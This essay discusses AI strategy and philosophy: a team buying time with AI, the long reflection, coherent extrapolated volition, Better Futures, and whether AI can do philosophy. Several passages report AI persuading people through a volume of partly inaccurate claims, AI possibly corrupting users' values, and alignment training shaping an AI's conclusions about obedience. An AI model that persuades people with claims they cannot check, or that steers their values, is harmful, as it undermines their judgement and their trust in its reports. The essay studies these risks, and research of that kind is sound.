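The team has to win without using an unsafe AI, and this condition matters most for judging SIAI's work. If narrow AI is enough to stop all rivals, almost all of Friendliness theory can wait until afterwards. If it isn't, the team must know how to control a dangerous AI before it can gain any time, though controlling it for one limited task may not require a complete theory of Friendliness.

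If all four conditions hold, SIAI's early work loses most of its value, but people still need to learn beforehand how to recognise and avoid irreversible steps.

### Which philosophy can wait

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives advice on how to divide research between now and later. *Superintelligence 29*, from the book's online reading group, summarises this advice. Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. If mathematicians would prove a theorem in 2040 anyway, somebody who proves it in 2030 gives the world ten extra years to use it, but those years are worth very little if nobody needs the theorem before 2040.

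For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an early answer has little value, and later people or machines will probably be better at finding it. Bostrom therefore recommends postponing these questions in favour of ones with a deadline, including AI safety. Karnofsky also expected better tools, but he thought they would arrive before the deadline, so he concluded that work on AI safety could wait too.

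Under Bostrom's division, only part of Friendly AI research can wait. A complete theory of the good could wait if people have a safe way to put off using it. Work on how to state goals to a powerful system and how to notice irreversible mistakes has to happen before anyone switches on such a system.

One reader disagreed completely. He thought the hardest questions in the book were about what people mean by "value", and that philosophy lagged behind every other field needed to answer them. He wrote that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction would slow down all of science and wait for philosophy to catch up. This dictator resembles the team that buys time. If somebody could do this, the reader's plan would be attractive and compatible with Bostrom's reasons. Without such a dictator, a philosopher who works on a timeless question has to hope that nobody will need the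 answer before it is found.

Bostrom also recommends projects that look good across many possible situations and moral views. Another reader objected that this may mean passing up a project with a better expected result just because its effects are less certain. The reader granted that the advice could still make sense if people tend to overrate their own projects. A team that has just won control of the world has particular reason to suspect that it is doing this, so it might be wise to choose steps that people with very different values would accept.

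### The long reflection

Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed that humanity put off its largest decisions. They call this the long reflection. MacAskill, writing for Forethought in January 2026, described it as a stable state in which people, safe from calamity, debate what the good life is and what the most flourishing society would be.

The proposal fits the third condition for buying time very well, since its purpose is to avoid settling the future too soon. But it assumes the world is already safe. People can't reflect for centuries if anyone might build a dangerous AGI next year, so they need either enough alignment research to make AGI safe or a reliable way to keep everyone from building it.

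Robin Hanson has criticized the idea because holding everyone back for so long would take a very strong world government. The government would have to forbid some actions that people could take on their own, such as settling other star systems, until the debate was over. Its officials would also have a reason to say that the debate needed more time. And a debate under a single government might reach conclusions that suit that government.

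A defender can reply that a treaty against a few irreversible acts would be enough, and that people could otherwise live and experiment freely. This version of the proposal is much less oppressive, but it may also be less stable, because the treaty would have to hold among many independent powers for a very long time. If the treaty had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

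Centuries of debate also might not improve people's values. People might stop listening to one another, or the most persuasive groups might win instead of the wisest. Extra time helps only if people have ways of arguing that tend to correct mistakes.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of a more general idea he calls viatopia. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes his definition, a state in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". He compares pursuing it to a teenager's getting a good education while unsure what career to choose. People could pursue viatopia without pausing everything else to debate.

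In a February interview, MacAskill told Wiblin (2026) that it would be a mistake to aim directly at a particular utopia, because people would build in errors they can't yet see. He also thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to build it. That counts against leaving control to a small team that has won it, even if the team sincerely intends to reflect. If people choose this path, they can postpone working out what is good, but they need research on institutions that can prevent disaster without making the current distribution of power permanent.

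### Letting an AI work out what people would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal replaces centuries of human debate with a prediction of where it would lead. He thought a Friendly AI should begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, insofar as their wishes would then agree.

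Yudkowsky explained the basic idea with an example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky extended this idea from missing facts to moral growth. If Fred wants to kill someone out of hatred, but also wishes to become a person without hatred, the AI should take that wish into account.

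He used three terms for what can go wrong with such a prediction:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might develop in several directions, with different wishes in each.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now.

The AI would consider how strong and consistent people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, consistent wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement before doing something than before preventing it. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

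Basing an AI's goals on what people would want on reflection lets its programmers avoid writing down their own moral code, which they might get wrong. The result is only a starting point, since people may, on reflection, want some other procedure or no such AI at all. The programmers still choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that leaving the decision to humanity is also a choice.

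He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been horrified by its best features. Even most opponents of slavery, he thought, would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A judge from the present could block moral progress for the same reason, but without a judge, people might not notice that the procedure had gone wrong. Karnofsky's reporting machine has the same problem, because users who reject whatever shocks them will reject obvious disasters and perhaps some improvements.

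LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be extremely difficult to build, and human values may not converge. Within two days of writing his essay on it, Yudkowsky noticed that he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a nice place to live. He also acknowledged that he might drop the idea the following year.

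For a team in control, this plan requires more Friendly AI research in advance than any other proposal here. The team must already know how to give a powerful AI a goal and keep that goal fixed while the AI improves itself, and it needs a mathematical definition of extrapolation. The team can leave most specific moral questions open. An AI may or may not be able to answer those questions well, but even the best answers would be useless if the team couldn't make the AI act on them.

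### Whether a good future comes by default

The commenter's argument would matter much less if nearly any civilisation that avoids disaster would reach a good future. A team that prevented catastrophe could then leave the rest to ordinary human decency. MacAskill (2025) questions this hope in the essay series *Better Futures*.

The series separates Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is the product of the two. Suppose Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent of the best possible value. The product is 8 percent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, whereas doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16 percent. If Flourishing were already 95 percent, most of the remaining gain would come from improving the chance of survival.

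*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, and that even a very rich civilisation could commit a moral catastrophe. The authors' summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), compares the search for such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large and near, or if they navigate well. In this analogy, a group that controlled the world would control the ship, but could still lack a good map.

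The target may be narrow partly because the value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together. If a civilisation achieves 80 percent of what is possible on each of ten independent factors, it gets only about 11 percent of the best possible value. It could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the value by treating some kind of being terribly. But if the factors add instead of multiplying, the same civilisation gets 80 percent, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion looks much less worrying.

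*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the multiplication to hundreds of factors, in which case an average future might have only about 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. Work on Flourishing could then be far more important than even MacAskill claims, but such an extreme implication is also a reason to doubt the model.

People can also lose a good future through early decisions that don't threaten their survival. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in without extinction. A team that takes control of the world creates a distribution of power that could become locked in this way. Its first decisions about who may vote, own property or build AI could therefore matter as much as any weapon it used to gain control.

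If a wide range of futures would be good, the team mainly needs research on avoiding disaster, and most of the theory of what is good is optional. If only a narrow range would be good, people need that theory even after they have removed every danger from AI, though they may have a long time to develop it. Yudkowsky's hard problem of building an AI that doesn't kill everyone covers only the need to avoid disaster.

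The critic's more serious objection is that the multiplication uses factors between zero and one, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A cruel regime with permanent control might produce one. If Flourishing were −10 percent under such a regime, an 80 percent chance of survival would give an expected value of −8 percent, and certain survival would lower it to −10 percent. In that case, the most important work is keeping the regime from gaining control, because it might not allow the research that would show what it was doing wrong.

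## Whether AI could answer questions about values

If Karnofsky's philosopher AI existed and people had good reason to trust it, a team that had won control of the world could ask it how to use that control. In the emails that he and Tallinn published, Karnofsky thought a less capable tool would be enough, since any tool that was very helpful in philosophy or the social sciences "could do the trick".

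Language models already speed up philosophical research by finding objections and relevant papers. This help may not be enough, because philosophers still have to answer the questions themselves.

### What to reward

Developers can train an AI by giving it examples to imitate or by rewarding it for good results. There are plenty of examples of philosophy, but philosophers contradict one another, and an AI that imitates them learns to write like them without learning which of them is right. To surpass them, it needs a reward for good philosophy.

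Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, illustrates how hard it is to define that reward. A machine that predicts people very well sets out two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the machine predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. Defenders of taking both accept these figures but argue that the machine has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both always gets the player $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

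In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a forum essay, one reader was surprised that anyone who knew the average payoffs in Newcomb's problem would still want both boxes. Another replied that the averages are practically part of the puzzle, so the two sides can't be disagreeing about them. A developer who wants to reward the right answer therefore has to take a side. Rewarding whatever most experts believe would teach the machine majority opinion. A developer could instead reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion, as a teacher might give a high mark to an essay she disagrees with. This is more promising, but it is limited by the markers' ability to recognise good reasoning, and a superhuman philosopher is supposed to reason better than they do.

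*AI philosophy competition* announces an essay contest with $11,000 in prizes, judged by philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. The contest may show how good AI philosophy looks to experts, but it can't show whether the winning conclusions are true, since the judges may disagree about that themselves.

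### Philosophy as a method nobody understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has argued for years that this problem is more serious than most AI researchers assume. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he described philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Philosophy lets people deal with unfamiliar cases, such as whether insects or computer programs deserve moral concern. A machine-learning system may respond to an unfamiliar case confidently and almost at random, whereas a person can notice that it is strange, feel confused and start to think.

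Dai compared philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep revising its output forever. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops at the correct answer, but an observer never knows whether another revision is coming. Similarly, there may be no fixed number of objections and replies that would settle a philosophical debate, whereas a proof can settle a mathematical one.

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from this in ways that change how one does both in future. A developer might train an AI to imitate only the evaluation, then have a computer search for the argument the AI scores highest. Dai thought this might work but saw no grounds for confidence, because it leaves out the other two activities. Those are very hard to imitate, since there are few examples of people having new philosophical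 ideas, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's mind changes.

Even with a very good evaluator, the results can be much less reliable if a computer doesn't propose ideas the way people do. Suppose the evaluator accepts 95 percent of sound arguments and 5 percent of unsound ones. If philosophers propose 1,000 arguments and 300 are sound, the evaluator accepts 320, of which 89 percent are sound. If a computer generates 1,000 arguments and only 10 are sound, the evaluator accepts about 59, of which only 16 percent are sound. Searching for the highest score may make this worse, because the search can find the arguments that the evaluator overrates most.

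One commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose an action that most of the models found acceptable. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that people wouldn't test for, because they didn't yet know the problems existed. Models can also make the same errors. Kohli found that nine AI judges together gave about as much information as two independent ones.

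### Whether AI widens the gap

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai listed the ways he knew of for people to get the philosophy right once they have powerful AI:

1. People solve the important problems beforehand and program in the answers.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or simulates people who do the reasoning.
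4. People stop technological progress and take as long as they need for reflection.
5. AI systems obey their users and keep them safe, and enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually.

Karnofsky's philosopher AI could belong to the second or the third, depending on whether its builders understood how it reasoned. Dai thought something would probably go wrong with any of the five because of commercial competition and the difficulty of coordinating. He also thought there was a significant chance that people would be lucky, and that reaching a fairly good future would need less philosophy than he feared.

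Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful about the fifth. He argued in the comments that an obedient AI could help people understand philosophical reasoning, so they wouldn't need to understand it first. Dai replied that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, and that if AI is bad at philosophy, it won't help much with this but will meanwhile speed up technology.

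Shah then pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Dai's argument requires AI to widen the gap faster than it would have grown anyway. Shah doubted this, because AI can learn from the great deal of philosophical writing on the internet. He also suggested that people are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering. He admitted that these intuitions were fragile.

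Dai replied that experiments reveal when technical work has gone wrong, so developers can push AI much harder in technical fields and still correct their mistakes. He also argued that companies will spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. In a January 2024 post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he complained that more people were visibly working on AI's ability to draw hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

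In 2026, AI agents did far better on alignment problems that had a benchmark than on open research questions, which fits Dai's first reply fairly well. But both are kinds of empirical research, so the difference may not carry over to ethics.

Shah also suggested that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress had improved the world faster than new technology had corrupted people's values. He immediately noticed the weakness in this argument. If technology had corrupted people's values, they would now judge the result by those values and probably approve of it.

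### Philosophy as one science among others

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai assumes. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he considers it a science, like mathematics, with methods no more distinctive than those of any other science. In his view, progress comes mainly from small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than from a few visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at once.

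Dai objects that people have at least rough formal accounts of how mathematics and science work, but nothing similar for philosophy. Anyone who holds that philosophy is just another science has to explain why people understand its methods so much less well. The essay presents Williamson's view for consideration but concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three other reasons for hope. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly. Very capable AI could also devise better ways to make AI good at philosophy. And people evidently know some philosophical truths, so whatever ability lets them do so could presumably work in a machine. The third reason is a good answer to the view that machines can't do philosophy even in principle, but developers would still need a way to recognise that ability once they had built it. The essay also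 considers a less ambitious possibility, in which improved versions of today's models make competent philosophical decisions without solving every question.

People can also recognise a good argument they would never have thought of. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they have the same duty to save a distant stranger at a similar cost. Few readers could have invented the argument, but most can see why it is persuasive and look for a relevant difference between the two cases. A philosopher AI that produced many arguments of this quality would be very useful, even if people still disagreed about them, as they do about Singer's.

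Some moral arguments have parts that a machine can check. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* suggests that language models may soon be able to find new proofs in moral philosophy, if they can't already. Here is a simple proof of the kind philosophers use when they compare populations. World A contains 100 people, each with a welfare of 10. World A+ contains the same people and 900 others whose lives are worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. World B contains 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each. Suppose somebody accepts three principles:

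- Adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse, so A+ is no worse than A.
- If two worlds have the same number of people, the one with more total welfare, more equally shared, is better. B has a total of 2,000 and A+ has 1,900, so B is better than A+.
- If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

Anyone who accepts all three principles has to prefer B, where everybody is much worse off than anybody in A. A computer can verify that this follows, but not whether people should accept the conclusion or give up one of the principles. Still, an AI that found many such conflicts would narrow down the sets of moral beliefs that somebody could consistently hold, which is part of what a team planning the future would need.

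The same forum post warns against training AI directly to be better at philosophy. People find it very hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct, so the training might mainly make the AI better at persuading them of wrong ones.

### Moral advice from language models

People already rate AI moral advice highly. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher.

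Another study from the same year suggests that such ratings can miss serious faults. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set good consequences against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second experiment found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to perform it. A good adviser wouldn't change its view because of this difference in wording.

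The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may not have these particular biases. But the second study found a fault without needing the right answers to the dilemmas. Researchers can test a philosopher AI for consistency in the same way, even where experts disagree. Passing would not show that its views were right, because a fanatic's views can also be consistent.

### When agreement stops being evidence

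If people can't check a moral answer by experiment, they may have to rely on whether careful readers find the argument convincing. AI's skill at persuasion weakens this test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who had chatted about a non-political topic.

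The debaters had voted on which proposals to argue for and had spent an average of eight paid hours each preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the same AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they remained less persuasive than the AI.

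AI seems to have won mainly through volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

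The study tested persuasion about public policy, not moral reasoning. All the persuaders argued for the same side of each issue, so the study doesn't establish that AI could have persuaded people of the opposite views as easily. But it does show why a reader's agreement may be weaker evidence that an argument is sound when a skilled AI has written it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking an argument equally likely to be sound or unsound, and normally accepts 70 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones. If the reader accepts the argument, the chance that it is sound rises to 70 percent. Now suppose a persuasive AI gets the reader to accept 90 percent of sound arguments and 70 percent of unsound ones. The reader accepts more arguments, but accepting one now raises the chance that it is sound only to 56 percent.

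The study also gives some hope for slower methods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Philosophers who can take months over an argument, limit its length and hear an AI argue the other side should be harder to mislead than someone in a 14-minute chat. Fact-checking would help less than it does in politics, because many steps in a moral argument aren't factual claims.

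Dai wanted AI that could itself distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He feared that without this ability, even a well-meaning AI might corrupt its users' values just by asking them questions. Shah replied that an AI could hold back its risky questions until it had helped its users work out which ones were dangerous. This approach depends on the AI recognising which questions might be risky before anyone has a theory of the danger.

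### A philosopher that people have trained to agree

Training AI models to be safe and to do what people want may also make them worse at philosophy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a philosophically competent AI should have its own doubts about morality, including about whether serving human wishes is right. Alignment training could suppress these doubts because they make the AI less obedient. For example, the AI might conclude that there are no objective moral facts because that view fits best with being sure that obedience isn't wrong. Its users would then get a conclusion that came from its training rather than from the arguments.

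One possible answer is to separate thinking from acting. An AI could lay out the best case against obeying people and still obey them, as a civil servant can criticise a policy and then carry it out. To investigate whether training can reliably produce this separation, researchers could compare a model's philosophical writing before and after alignment training.

AI systems will need some philosophical judgement to apply ideas such as honesty and harm to situations that nobody has considered. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that people won't be able to make all these judgements for them. He wants AI to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and he accepts that other intelligent beings might reflect differently without making any mistake. If he is right, a machine could be superhuman at philosophy and still reach conclusions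 that its makers would never accept. People would therefore have to choose which way of reflecting to build into it before they could hand over any other question about values.

### Decisions that come too early for AI advice

An AI that is good at philosophy can help only with decisions that people make after it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as what rights to give digital beings that may have feelings, and who may claim resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these decisions to later AI systems, so making AI safe is only part of the preparation.

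Some questions about values, such as how large the human population should be, don't need an answer this decade, and an AI that is good at ethics might well help people think about them later. But if one country claims most of the resources in space before such an AI exists, the AI's advice may change nothing, because that country will have little reason to give them up. In such cases people can sometimes make a temporary arrangement, such as a claim that expires after 20 years, and put off the permanent decision until they have better help.

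The gap Dai worries about would make the early decisions harder. Suppose that for ten years technology advances ten times as fast as it does now, while moral thinking advances only twice as fast. People would face a century's worth of new choices with 20 years' worth of moral thinking. Even an excellent philosopher AI might come too late for most of those choices if it arrived in the tenth year.
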